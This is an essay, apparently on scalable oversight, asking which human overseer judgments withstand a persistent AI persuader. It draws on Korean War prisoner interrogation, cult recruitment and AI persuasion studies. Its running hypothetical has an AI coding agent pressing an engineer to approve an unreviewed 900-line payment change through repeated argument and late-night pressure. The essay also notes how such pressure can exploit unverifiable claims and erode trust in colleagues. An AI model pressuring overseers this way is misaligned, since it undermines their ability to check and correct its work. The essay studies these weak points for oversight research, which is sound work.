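# Which human judgments hold up against a persistent and capable persuader

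## The question and the kinds of judgment at stake

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person decides whether to accept what an AI system produces, claims or asks permission to do. This person, the overseer, may be a contractor who rates answers while a company trains a model, an auditor who looks into suspicious behaviour, or a programmer who approves changes to software. The quality of oversight depends on the overseer's judgment, which the AI system can try to influence by arguing back. The system then acts as a persuader, meaning a person, group or AI system that tries to change what someone believes, values or does. AI systems don't tire or run out of facts as human persuaders do, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that they already shift opinions further than champion debaters and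 professional canvassers do. The question is which of an overseer's judgments would hold up against such a persuader.

The question matters because most plans for supervising very capable AI assume that some human judgments will hold up. It is part of a wider problem called scalable oversight, which is how to reward good behaviour in an AI system when people cannot efficiently judge that behaviour themselves. According to the *Cognitive Science* research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the usual strategy is to reduce hard problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. In consultancy, a simpler set-up, the judge hears only one adviser. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes debate as an amplifier. A judge who can follow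 arguments she could not have invented, and who corrects a bias once someone points it out, reaches better answers than she would alone, but one who welcomes whatever confirms a prejudice reaches worse ones. Irving and Askell suspect that the outcome depends on whether judges are above some threshold of ability, and say it is unclear whether people are above it.

Seven years later, protocols still assume one human who can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Their example of a subtask that may not fit this assumption is judging how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether a newer model is scheming, that is, covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Experts may keep disagreeing about that however finely the problem is divided. Training on human approval also rewards errors that reviewers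 miss just as it rewards correct work, so the remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers are weakest. A high average score for human judges is therefore little reassurance unless we also know where their judgment is weak.

People want AI's help where expert judgment is unreliable, but they need human judgment to know whether that help is any good. *Confirmation bias* (2025) calls this a dependency trap. Human judgments enter every stage of alignment (the effort to make AI systems behave as people want), from choosing training data to auditing finished systems. Yet in *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find these judgments "strikingly under-examined".

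An AI coding agent might ask an engineer to approve a change tonight to the service that handles her company's card payments. The agent has found that the service sometimes charges a customer twice, and it has rewritten the code that retries failed payments. The change is 900 lines long and covers two modules. She wrote one module three years ago and has never read the other. The agent answers every question immediately and at length, and if she refuses, it will return in an hour with a better argument.

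### Compliance, belief change and conversion

Suppose she clicks "approve". She may still think the change is unsafe, and have clicked because it was late and the agent kept asking. This is compliance, which means doing or saying what the persuader wants, whether or not one believes it. Or she may have come to think the change is safe. This is belief change, a change in what a person privately holds to be true or right. Or, after months of this, she may trust the agent's account of the system over her colleagues', and still do so after the company has switched the agent off. This would be conversion, a change of belief and allegiance that lasts after the pressure ends.

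What people say and what they privately believe can differ in practice, and pressure can even push the two in opposite directions. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman demonstrated this in an early study, which he looks back on in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006). Seventh-grade pupils received a message about comic books that contradicted their own opinions, then wrote essays giving their views. Some were strongly encouraged to agree with the message and assured of a reward for doing so, while others had much more freedom. The first group's essays conformed more, but the second group's private attitudes, measured by a separate questionnaire, changed more, even among pupils whose essays disagreed with the message.

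In a later experiment, Kelman played Black college freshmen one of four recorded interviews about school segregation. The speaker came across as powerful, attractive, credible or none of these. The students then answered three questionnaires: one under the speaker's surveillance, one with the speaker in mind but not watching, and one with neither. Agreement with the powerful speaker depended on surveillance, agreement with the attractive speaker depended on having him in mind, and agreement with the credible speaker depended on neither. Kelman uses "compliance" only for change that depends on surveillance, a narrower use than the one above.

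Kelman's account of the attractive speaker grew out of a simpler distinction between public conformity and private acceptance. He gave up that distinction after looking at religious converts and at reported cases of brainwashing. Brainwashing, a term that a 1951 book on China brought into English, is the disputed claim that techniques of influence can override a person's will and install new beliefs. The people in both groups had changed their beliefs, but the new beliefs still depended heavily on outside support, so a sincere change of mind does not by itself amount to a conversion.

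Declaring a new belief does not prove that a person holds it. Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*, define conversion as giving up one ordered view of the world for another. They separate "verbal converts", who professed belief, from "total converts", who showed it in deeds, because people can easily claim beliefs they don't hold. People can also act against their beliefs. Schein, Schneier and Barker (1961), in *Coercive Persuasion*, report that most collaboration by American prisoners in Korea involved no ideological change.

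It matters to an overseer whether the engineer merely complied or changed her mind. A manager who asks her in private may still learn her real opinion if she merely complied, but asking again will not help if her belief has changed.

### Seven kinds of judgment

Her verdict on the change looks like one judgment, but it contains several, and a persuader may need to bend only one of them.

1. Direct perception and memory. She sees that the change deletes a line that locks a customer's record during payment. She remembers that nobody agreed to this last week.
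2. Facts she can check independently. An independent check is a test of a claim whose result the persuader cannot influence. The agent reports that all tests pass, and she can run them on a machine it cannot reach. If the agent also wrote the tests, the check is less independent than it looks.
3. Facts she cannot check. The agent claims that the fault would return under a load that occurs once a year. AISI warns that auditors may often be unfamiliar with the code they review, which puts many claims in this class.
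4. The quality of an argument. Two retries can overlap; does it follow that the lock must go? She can find a gap in the reasoning without knowing whether the premises are true.
5. Whom to trust. The agent, a colleague who objects and a second AI reviewer disagree. AISI notes that people can judge experts' trustworthiness from surface features such as tone and confidence, and asks whether AI systems offer similar signals. A system that learns from approval may simply acquire the right tone.
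6. Moral and value judgments. Is it acceptable to risk corrupting a few customers' records in order to spare many a double charge? Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, stress that values vary with context and change over time, and ask how contact with AI changes them.
7. Decisions to act or approve. She clicks, or she does not.

Whether a fact can be checked depends on the time and help available. With a week and a second engineer, she could test the claim about the yearly load, but at ten at night she may not even run the tests. A persuader can therefore gain a good deal from time pressure alone, without saying anything false. Debate can't help a judge who has nothing to check. Irving and Askell give the example of a coin flip that two debaters have seen and the judge has not. The judge may need to check very little, though. In a game they tried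 informally, two people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel to the judge. The honest player usually won by making the liar commit to claims about ever smaller regions of the picture. Irving and Askell distrust this result because human liars struggle to invent details quickly and an AI might not.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, which do not. People can still do some fuzzy tasks well, such as telling whether a picture contains a bus, without being able to write down the rule. The dangerous tasks are the fuzzy ones where human judgment is also systematically wrong. Judgments about arguments, trust and values are more likely to be in this group than perceptual judgments are.

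Decisions need their own class because they do not simply follow belief. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models urged UK adults to sign real petitions. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. Yet the conditions that most improved opinions of a petition were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across fifteen conditions and 0.18 across eight strategies, though with so few points a moderate correlation could go unnoticed. Opinions also moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who had. An agent may therefore be able to get an engineer who already half agrees to click without changing her opinion.

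A persuader may not need to persuade the person who approves its requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of requests to run single commands, though they reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the 97% is weak evidence of poor judgment. In a more worrying controlled study, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, and the refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Nobody was arguing with the testers, so these figures measure habit and attention. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the study in support of replacing such requests with an automated check.

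### What it means for a judgment to hold

A judgment can be robust in three senses: it changes little under pressure, it changes only toward the truth, or it changes but recovers when the pressure ends.

How little a judgment moves under persuasion is the easiest of these to measure and the easiest to overrate. Stability is worth having only where the judgment was sound to begin with. An engineer who rejects everything the agent proposes cannot be talked into a bad change, but will also reject a fix for a bug that charges customers twice.

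The most useful property an overseer's judgment could have is to move only toward the truth, since she could then listen to the agent safely. To test for this property, experimenters must know the right answer and have persuaders argue for both right and wrong ones. The contest with debaters and canvassers gives reason to doubt that people's judgments have it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had made things up. The test may not apply to value judgments, because people do not agree on what the truth would be.

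Recovery helps only if the pressure stops and the damage can be undone. If the agent comes back every hour, the engineer may never get enough quiet for her doubts to return. If she has approved the deletion of customer records, she may not be able to get them back the next morning. Where recovery is likely, however, a compulsory delay before irreversible steps is useful. Irving and Askell make the related point that inaction is usually a safe fallback, and that people facing a possibly catastrophic decision can wait and gather more data.

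### Measuring how far a persuader moves people

Most experiments on persuasion report a persuasive effect, which is the difference in average attitude, in percentage points, between people who met the persuader and a control group that did not. Suppose 200 engineers rate from 0 to 100 how much they agree that a certain change is safe. Half are randomly assigned to an AI system that argues for the change, and the other half to a chat about gardening.

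| Average agreement | Before | Just after | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the persuader | 40 | 55 | 46 |
| Control group | 40 | 43 | 44 |
| Difference | 0 | 12 | 2 |

The first group rose by 15 points. The control group heard no arguments but still rose by 3, perhaps because the change seemed familiar on a second look. The persuasive effect is therefore 55 − 43 = 12 points. Durability, the share of that effect that remains at a later follow-up, is 2 ÷ 12, or about 17%.

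An average persuasive effect can hide how many people the AI persuaded to approve, which is what an overseer most needs to know. Suppose every engineer starts at 40, the control group stays there, and anyone above 50 approves. If the AI moves everyone by 12 points, they all reach 52 and approve. If it moves one in five by 60 points and leaves the rest unchanged, the average effect is still 12 points, but only a fifth approve.

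Real figures follow a similar pattern. Hackenburg and colleagues compared people who had argued with an AI about UK policies, for a median of 14 minutes, with people who had chatted with one about a neutral topic. Among those who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which also compares treated people with a control group, reports that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. Both studies measured political opinions, so a fall in the effect shows recovery only in the sense that people returned toward their earlier views, whether or not those views were right.

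### What each kind of evidence can contribute

No single study answers the question, because none combines a tireless and highly skilled persuader, months of exposure, serious stakes, a known right answer and a control group. Accounts of prisoners and of high-control groups, which regulate much of their members' time, contacts, information and conduct, involve long exposure and serious stakes but rarely include a fair comparison. Schein and colleagues interviewed fifteen former civilian prisoners, chosen because they had experienced the full force of the Chinese programme. Lofland and Stark had complete information on 15 of the 21 converts in one small religious group. All 15 fitted their model of conversion, but they had built the model by observing that same group.

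Laboratory studies of social pressure have control groups and often a known right answer, but their sessions are short and the stakes are low. Experiments with AI persuaders involve large numbers of people and the relevant kind of persuader, but most use brief, paid conversations, and the results may not carry over to ordinary life. For example, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field trial in which only 44% of the covertly targeted group had even one conversation where the assistant argued its assigned side. Experiments with people who check AI work come closest to the engineer's situation, but a study like Anthropic's has no persuader. Records of deployed chatbots can show long and repeated contact, but not what the same users would have believed without it. For a persuader more capable than any yet tested, we have only models and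 arguments, whose premises must come from the other evidence.

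## Prisoners of war and other captives

During the Korean War (1950–53), Chinese and North Korean captors tried to influence several thousand prisoners over whom they had almost complete control. They decided what prisoners ate and read and which of their letters reached home, and they could keep trying to persuade them for months or years. If brainwashing is possible, it should have worked under these conditions.

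### Where the word brainwashing came from

The American journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" to English readers and made it widely known with his 1951 book *Brainwashing in Red China*. He took it from the Chinese phrase *hsi nao*, which Schein and colleagues translate as "cleansing the mind". The phrase meant clearing away the old society's ideas so that a person could take a place in the new one. The more usual Chinese term was "thought reform". The authorities applied thought reform to the whole population, assuming that anyone who had grown up outside a Communist society held wrong attitudes and needed re-education.

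The English word soon came to cover much more. American airmen held by the Chinese confessed to germ warfare, and civilians released from Chinese prisons told reporters in Hong Kong that they had been spies and had deserved their punishment. Many people in the West concluded that the Communists had a new weapon against the mind. Edgar Schein, a US Army psychologist, had interviewed prisoners of war as they came home. His *Brainwashing* (1960) traces the fear partly to a guess that the captors had turned Ivan Pavlov's work on conditioning into a method of breaking people, a link he considers very doubtful. He cites Lawrence Hinkle and Harold Wolff's 1956 study of Communist interrogation, among others, for a plainer account in which Soviet and Chinese methods owed much to the secret police of earlier regimes.

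The Soviets and the Chinese wanted different things from a prisoner. Soviet interrogators isolated him completely and worked towards a confession for a public trial. The Chinese put him among prisoners who were further along in their reform, and expected him to reform too.

### The camp programme

Soldiers captured by the Chinese expected torture, but many got a handshake and the words "Congratulations, you have been liberated". Their captors told them that they were not enemies but men whom capitalists had tricked into fighting, and that anyone willing to learn the truth would be treated leniently. Conditions in the first winter were appalling, and according to Schein, more than 40% of the prisoners died within six months from hunger, cold, illness and untreated wounds. The Chinese blamed the shortages on United Nations (UN) bombing and gave extra food and medicine to men who cooperated.

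From the spring of 1951, conditions improved in the permanent camps, where the Chinese set about breaking up the prisoners as a group. They moved the officers out, and later the sergeants and corporals, and put low-ranking or cooperative men in charge of the squads. They also moved out any new leader who emerged. They banned every organised activity they did not sponsor, including religious services. They recruited informers and then let prisoners know that their private conversations had been overheard, so that a man could not be sure of his best friend. An interrogator might show a prisoner military information in another man's handwriting, without mentioning that the other man had copied it from a manual the Chinese already owned.

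The captors also controlled the prisoners' reading and mail. Camp libraries held only pro-Communist material. Guards delivered a letter only if it contained bad news or nothing important. Otherwise they told the prisoner that no mail had come, and left him to conclude that his family had given him up. His own letters went out only if he included some peace propaganda.

The captors then sought small written concessions. Most prisoners had to write their life stories, and interrogators blamed each misfortune in them on American society. They also had to sign a long list of camp rules. Months later, the commandant might accuse a man of breaking one by spitting in the wrong place, and offer to spare him serious punishment if he criticised himself before his company. Group self-criticism, which was central to thought reform in China, never took hold among these prisoners. They mocked it by slipping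 in American slang, though Schein thinks watching a comrade humiliate himself still hurt the others.

Throughout, the captors rewarded cooperation with fruit, cigarettes and freedom to move around the camp. Essay competitions offered food as prizes, and the most pro-Communist essay always won. "Progressives" could wear a peace dove on the lapel. The captors gave smaller rations to prisoners who resisted and sent persistent offenders to hard labour in a separate compound.

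By Schein's account, this won the Chinese plenty of usable propaganda but almost no converts. Most men withdrew into themselves and cooperated only as much as they needed to survive. Chinese documents suggest that the camp authorities had reached a similar view early on. Qu (2023), in *A Cold Conflict amid a Hot War*, finds that the commissars had expected "proletariat brothers" deceived by Wall Street, but met many men who rallied around the Ku Klux Klan to resist them. From about the middle of 1951, the commissars largely gave up ideological conversion and concentrated on control, setting prisoners against one another and getting them to police themselves. The camps are therefore weaker evidence that beliefs can withstand pressure, because for most of the war the captors were not trying very hard to change them, although they had stopped trying because it wasn't working.

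### How many collaborated

After the war, American newspapers reported that one prisoner in three had collaborated with the enemy. The sociologist Albert Biderman, who had studied the returning airmen, disputed this in a book. According to Time's review, *Collaboration in Korea*, he argued that officials who wanted stricter Army discipline had put out inflated estimates, and that most of the supposed collaboration was trivial or token. Even after Biderman's book, *The Code of Conduct* (Wolters, 1971), a thesis by an Air Force officer, repeated the claim that nearly a third of the prisoners had served the Communists as informers or propagandists.

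Much of the disagreement is about what counts as giving way. The Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War published the official figures in *POW The Fight Continues After the Battle* (1955). It counted 7,190 captured Americans, of whom 2,730 died in the camps and 4,428 came home. Julius Segal, who led a research team for the Army, classified 3,323 returning soldiers by their conduct, and Wolters summarises his results. The table is ordered from the loosest definition to the strictest.

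| What the man did | Share of prisoners | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Told interrogators more than name, rank, number and date of birth | Nearly all | Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War |
| Committed at least one act of collaboration | 10% to 70%, depending on the criterion | Schein |
| Earned a recommendation for court-martial or dishonourable discharge | 15% of 3,323 soldiers | Segal, in Wolters |
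| Behaved in ways that the services questioned on his return | 565 of 4,428 (13%) | Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War |
| Faced a chargeable accusation of serious misconduct after investigation | 192 of 4,428 (4%) | Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War |
| Refused to go home | 21 men | Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War |

The 192 were only suspects. By July 1955 courts-martial had convicted six of them, and 112 cases were still pending. Even among the 21 who stayed behind, who seem the most likely to have been converted, the committee thought that few were sincere. Some of the 21 had informed on fellow prisoners and had good reason to fear going home.

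Segal called the 15% in the table "participators". Another 5% were "resisters", men who had been recommended for a decoration or had committed at least two distinct acts of resistance. The remaining 80% were in the middle, with little on record against them or conflicting reports about them. His team compared 579 men from the three groups in detail. Participators and resisters did not differ in age, education, occupation, religion, rank or length of service, but promises of reward influenced 92% of the participators and only 10% of the resisters. Researchers who already knew that a man had collaborated may have been quick to attribute it to rewards such as cigarettes.

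Physical abuse was more common among the resisters. More than three-quarters of the participators had faced little or no threat or violence, and only 3% had suffered severe mistreatment. Captors seem mostly to have used violence on men who had already refused, so these figures do not show that violence fails to produce compliance.

### The airmen's confessions

Captors pressed some prisoners, especially airmen, to confess to germ warfare. The committee reports that 38 of 78 men under various forms of duress signed confessions. *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions from Air Force Prisoners of War* (Biderman, 1957) draws on long interviews with 235 returned airmen, about half of whom had faced attempts to extract a false confession. Biderman found nothing new in the methods, which police and inquisitors had used for centuries. The Chinese interrogators were inept at first, but their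 success rate tripled as they gained experience.

In Biderman's analysis an interrogator had two jobs: to make a man willing to comply, and to teach him what he was supposed to say. For the first he lists eight measures:

1. isolation
2. control of everything the man saw and heard
3. exhaustion
4. threats
5. occasional favours
6. displays of complete power over his fate
7. degradation
8. the enforcement of trivial rules, which built a habit of obeying

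Torture is not on the list because inflicting pain was neither necessary nor particularly effective. Attempts that included violence were especially likely to fail completely.

Some men were forced to stand or sit at attention for very long periods, in one case day and night for a week with only brief breaks. The pain seemed to come from the prisoner's own effort to stay upright, so that he was fighting himself rather than the interrogator. He kept standing because he assumed that something worse would follow if he stopped. Usually it would not have, since most interrogators went no further than cuffs, slaps and kicks, but he had no safe way to find that out.

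Teaching prisoners what to confess was harder, because the Chinese wanted more than a signature. They also wanted a detailed account of the invented acts, remorse for them, and gratitude to the captors for a political awakening. They rarely stated these demands outright, so a prisoner had to work out from hints what his crime was and make his story fit what other prisoners had invented. One man's interrogation lasted two years. Many prisoners felt satisfaction when they finally understood what the interrogator wanted.

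Few airmen went through the full treatment, and none of them became the repentant criminal the Chinese wanted. Most of those under persistent pressure gave in only partly. A man might concede that he could have committed a crime without knowing it, write a confession full of deliberate contradictions, or confess and then take it back. Biderman thought it pointless to count those who "confessed" and those who "resisted", because everyone did some of both.

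He also notes that North Korean interrogators, who told prisoners which false statements to make, got their confessions faster. Much of the difficulty in getting a confession came from requiring the prisoner to be sincere. An AI system that only needs an approval from its overseer doesn't have to require sincerity.

### Civilians in Chinese prisons

Beliefs changed more in the prisons of mainland China, where the authorities held several hundred Western missionaries, businessmen and professionals. For most of them, thought reform was only a dull routine. Schein estimates that perhaps 50 at most experienced it in full, and almost all the apparent successes came from one prison in Peking.

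There the newcomer shared a cell with several Chinese prisoners who were further along in their own reform. They believed he was guilty and that the whole cell could advance only if he did. They pressured him around the clock for weeks or months. If he was manacled, he needed their help to eat and relieve himself. They would accept only a sincere confession, and at first he had no idea what to confess.

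Schein explains what happened next mainly by the prisoner's relationship with his cellmates, and very little by brutality. Over time the prisoner saw that his cellmates were sincere and were trying to reform themselves as well. He began to feel guilty about hating them and tried to understand how they saw him. From what they called "the people's standpoint", any act that could have harmed the Chinese people was a crime, whatever the intent. An innocent letter about a trip through farmland might have given economic information to the enemy. The prisoner still knew exactly what he had written, but he came to judge the letter differently. It helped that many of the cellmates' criticisms were fair. The missions did employ Chinese people as cooks and houseboys, and the embassy set did keep to itself.

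The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Western civilians and 15 Chinese intellectuals in Hong Kong after they had been through thought reform. According to Wolters's summary of his findings, all 25 Westerners had made incriminating confessions, after between two days and several weeks. Charles Vincent, a French doctor who had practised in China for 20 years, confessed after two days to espionage that he knew had never happened. Francis Luca, an Italian priest, had promised himself to say nothing false, and held out for two weeks. By then, he recalled, his mind was confused and he was asking himself, "Why don't they say exactly what they want me to say?"

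Vincent was lying and knew it. Luca's state is harder to describe. Prisoners like him could half believe that they were guilty from the people's standpoint, because they might agree that they had done a spy's work even though they had not been spies. Some went further on release, and one told the press that he had been "absolutely guilty of the crime of espionage", although Schein and colleagues found no evidence that any of these people had worked for the US government. The 25 out of 25 is not a rate for captives in general, since Lifton sought out people who had been through the programme. Schein knew of many prisoners whom the Chinese released without any damaging confession.

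The Chinese intellectuals had to go against values they had grown up with. Their course culminated in a final confession in which each denounced his own father, in a culture where a son was not supposed even to speak his father's name. Many were young and already rebelling against tradition, so thought reform pushed some of them in a direction they were already going. In both groups, Lifton found that the people who resisted most had a stronger sense of who they were, and that no type of character was immune.

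Schein also describes what became of the Americans who still seemed to be under Communist influence when they reached Hong Kong. Several changed their minds again at home and wondered how they could have believed what they had said. Several wavered between the two sides. Several others went on believing that they had been guilty and that the Chinese had treated them leniently, even when people around them were hostile. This last group are full converts, though Schein gives no exact number. He thought a change lasted if it fitted the person's other values and if people back home supported it. Critics of new religious movements later applied this account of the prisons to groups that hold nobody by force.

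### Chinese soldiers after thought reform

The Chinese army put its own soldiers through thought reform, and some of them later became prisoners of the UN forces. *Adjustment of Chinese Soldiers to the Communist Demand for Ideological Participation* (Kirkpatrick and Uliassi, 1959) analysed 43 interviews with these prisoners for the US Army. The persuaders knew the soldiers' language and customs and controlled nearly every hour of their day. A soldier had to learn the ideology, agree with it aloud and use it to judge even his smallest actions in front of his squad.

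Almost all of them quickly conformed, but far fewer believed what they were saying. One spent five days locked up alone after arguing that China would need its educated classes, then decided to say what his officers wanted to hear. Some did support the regime, at least in general terms. Others learned to be the first to shout slogans and to work the hardest so that nobody would suspect them. A commander could not have told them from the believers by watching them, and the regime benefited from their extra work.

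The strain did less psychological damage than Kirkpatrick and Uliassi had expected. The soldiers seem to have kept their life under the Communists separate from the rest of themselves. They felt little guilt about saying things they did not believe, and usually explained it by saying "I had to".

Repeating theories of history did not trouble the captives. Making statements against their parents or their former army hurt some of them, and confessing to personal crimes and feelings hurt the most. No one protested openly over an abstract disagreement. One party member had silently withheld his assent from an oath to renounce his family, but he publicly denounced the Communists when he learned that they had executed his parents.

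The sample leaves out the men who resisted most, whom the regime had probably killed or deported, and the most complete converts, who would have died rather than surrender. The interviews also took place in captivity, where what a man said he believed could decide his future. The dispute over which prisoners would go home was one reason the truce talks took two years, according to *The exchange of prisoners of war as a site of ideological confrontation*. Qu finds that the Americans also tried to convert their prisoners, gave up in 1951, and then ran their camps by "crude violence". *Introduction for The Hijacked War* describes Nationalist officers from Taiwan greeting one group of Chinese prisoners as "Anti-Communist Heroes" when the prisoners left UN custody. A prisoner who hoped for that welcome had good reason to tell an American interviewer that he had never believed what the regime taught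 him.

### Which judgments gave way

Prisoners' decisions about how to act were the easiest to change, usually without any change in their beliefs. Fear and hunger explain much of this, but Schein adds that a lot of the collaboration was unwitting or came from poor foresight. Men signed peace petitions without realising how skilfully the Chinese would use them. They might have foreseen this if they had talked it over, but by then they did not trust one another enough to do so.

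Judgments about whom to trust were therefore a second weak point. The captors only needed a prisoner to stop trusting his friends, not to start trusting his captors. This worked less well where the friendships were old. The Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War describes soldiers who had served in the same unit for years and who washed and nursed one another through illness. The captors got little cooperation from these soldiers.

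The captors did badly at persuading prisoners of false claims whenever the prisoners already knew the facts. For example, one lecturer told a roomful of Americans that very few of them owned cars. Prisoners were much easier to mislead about things they could not check, such as whether their families had written or whether a comrade had confessed.

The prisoners were not very good at judging arguments. Many were teenagers who had never heard of Karl Marx, and the political officers often knew more American history than they did. They could not answer the officers' arguments, but losing an argument rarely made anyone a Communist. Former factory workers coped better because they had already heard the arguments back home. Some former prisoners told the committee that if they had known more about Communism, they could have exposed its fallacies to their campmates. Psychologists later tried something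 similar when they inoculated people against persuasion by showing them weakened arguments and rebuttals.

Prisoners' values held up in the camps, although the appeal for peace won some real support. Values were more vulnerable in the Peking cells, where cellmates appealed to unselfishness and the good of humanity. Hardly anyone wants to reject these ideals and nobody fully lives up to them, so a prisoner could come to condemn his past while keeping his own ideals.

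Memory for events seems to have held up best. Vincent and most of the airmen knew they were making things up. It is hard to tell from interviews whether the civilians who still called themselves spies on release no longer remembered what really happened or had only redescribed it. Laboratory studies of false confession can distinguish these possibilities, because the experimenter knows what took place.

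All of this evidence comes from what people said afterwards, and there was no control group of similar men who had not been subjected to persuasion. In *Captivity Lore and Behavior in Captivity*, Biderman calls his interviewees "a very biased sample" because only about half of the prisoners had lived to be interviewed. The survivors also had reason to play down any belief they had felt. The services brought no one to trial where they found evidence of duress, so it was much safer for a man to say he had been forced than to admit he had been convinced.

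The camp lecturers were also not very good persuaders. They controlled nearly everything around the prisoners but misjudged their audience. An AI system arguing with an overseer would usually have no power over her food or mail but might know in detail how she thinks. The closest match in the Korean-era evidence is the Peking cellmates, who had months to learn what would move one particular man. They changed more minds than the lecturers did, but they could also coerce prisoners with manacles.

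## Who joins high-control groups and who leaves

In the 1970s, parents in America and Britain borrowed the word "brainwashing" from the Korean War to explain why their children had joined new religious movements. They most feared the Unification Church, whose members, nicknamed Moonies, believed that its Korean founder, Sun Myung Moon, was the Messiah. Many members gave up degrees or careers to raise money for him on the street. The Church did not lock people up, as the Chinese had during the war. If its methods could still override a person's will, most people who went through them should have joined, and researchers could check this by counting how many did.

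### From first visit to long membership

The sociologist Eileen Barker made the fullest count of who joined the Unification Church after attending its workshops, mostly in and around London. New recruits usually passed through a residential weekend workshop, over which the Church had almost complete control. Barker's *In God's Name* describes guests who were cut off from the outside world, could rarely talk to one another without a member present, and were often accompanied even to the bathroom. She reasoned that if this environment alone decided the outcome, every guest would join. Of the thousand or more guests she studied, 90% did not join.

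Several retellings of Barker's figures cover the later stages. The second and last rows below draw on a later book of hers, quoted in *Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'*, and on a 1984 *Spectator* review of her original study. The one-year figure comes from Iannaccone's *The Market for Martyrs*.

| Stage | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Attended a two-day workshop | 1,000 |
| Joined for more than a week | 80 to 100 |
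| Full-time members after one year | about 50 |
| Members after two years | 40 or fewer |

The retellings do not fully agree. Iannaccone puts the share who joined for more than a week at "fewer than 25%", perhaps because he counts people who stayed for further workshops without committing themselves. Barker's later book and The Spectator indicate that only about one guest in 25 was still a member two years later.

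Most people who met the Unification Church never attended a workshop. Iannaccone reports that fewer than 1 in 200 visitors to a Unification centre were still in the movement two years later. If nearly all lasting members came through workshops, and 1 in 25 workshop guests stayed, then at most about 1 in 8 visitors attended one.

The psychiatrist Marc Galanter found a similar pattern in an American study, *Psychological Induction into the Large-Group* (1980), which followed 104 guests through three weeks of workshops. Seventy-four left after the first weekend, 21 dropped out later, and 9 joined.

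These counts show that the technique was not irresistible, but the workshops may still have had an effect. Very few Londoners would have given up their careers for Moon without being invited to anything, so 4% is a large share after one weekend. We don't know how much of it the weekend caused, because the guests had chosen to come and none were randomly turned away for comparison. Barker met a few members who had joined after just reading the movement's scripture.

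Anthony and Robbins (2004), in *Conversion and "Brainwashing" in New Religious Movements*, cite a textbook argument that when influence works slowly and only on some people, those people explain the result more than the technique does. This seems too quick, because a persuader who can find people already inclined to join will still do well with a technique that works only on them.

Barker also depended on the Church for access. A member who disliked what other sociologists were writing about the movement asked whether she would study it, and Barker (2011) recalls that it then took about two years before she could start. The Church had reason to welcome her result, since a low success rate was a good defence against the charge of brainwashing. But the size of the movement supports her result. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, estimates that the Church never had more than 10,000 full-time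 members in the West at one time, although 30,000 or more may have passed through it during the 1970s.

### The Booneville camp

People on both sides of the brainwashing dispute treat the Church's operation at Booneville, in Northern California, as the strongest case for an effective technique. The sociologist John Lofland, who had studied the movement's first American converts in the early 1960s, returned to the movement in the 1970s and divided the Californian method into five steps: picking up, hooking, encapsulating, loving and committing.

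A member would start a conversation in a public place with a young person, often a traveller with a rucksack, and invite them to dinner. At dinner the guest had an attentive companion and heard a talk about general ideals, usually without learning that the hosts followed Moon. The hosts then invited the guest to a weekend on a farm, where lectures, singing and games filled the day and the companion stayed close by. Members were very affectionate towards the guest. Those who agreed to stay longer gradually took on the group's work and learned the rest of its doctrine.

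None of these steps requires much, and by the time guests learn who their hosts are, they may already be friends with them. People commonly join such groups this way. *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?* describes joining as a series of small decisions that each bring the person closer to the group's authority, often without their noticing. The concealment mattered too, because guests could not use what they had heard about the Moonies to decide whether to trust their hosts.

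The anthropologist Geri-Ann Galanti spent a weekend under an assumed identity at Camp K, another of the Church's camps in Northern California, expecting to see brainwashing. In *Brainwashing and the Moonies* (1984), she reports that she saw none, but that the members' subtle methods of socialisation influenced her even though she had come to study them.

The share of guests who joined is less certain for the Booneville camp than for London. The San Francisco Bay Area produced more American recruits than anywhere else, and observers generally thought the methods used there were more effective than those used in Britain. But Iannaccone says that full-time membership in the whole United States never exceeded a few thousand. If 100 guests had come to Booneville each week and half had stayed for good, the camp alone would have added 2,600 members a year.

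A recruiting target from the other side of the country supports the same conclusion. Steven Hassan, a former member who became a well-known critic of the Church, recalled that each member was supposed to bring in one new person a month, and that he recruited two in his first three months. If everyone had met the target and nobody had left, 100 members would have become more than 400,000 within a year.

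### What distinguished those who stayed

Lofland and Rodney Stark built their model of conversion on the early Unification Church, without naming it. Greil and Rudy list the model's conditions in order in *What Have We Learned from Process Models*. The first few describe the person who arrives. He feels lasting tension, tends to look for religious solutions, and is already seeking one when he meets the group at a turning point in his life. The later conditions describe what happens to his relationships. He forms a close bond with one or more members, his ties outside the group are weak or lose their influence, and intensive contact with members completes the process.

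Barker could test whether joiners differed from other people, because she compared them with guests who did not join and with people of similar age and background outside the movement. BRIN, a British archive of religious statistics, lists her questionnaire samples as 224 members, 217 workshop guests and 1,621 people who had applied to attend. The joiners were not especially weak or suggestible. They were disproportionately white, middle-class and idealistic, and many were looking for a religious answer to the world's problems. The Church offered them one, along with a way to measure their progress in dollars raised and guests brought in.

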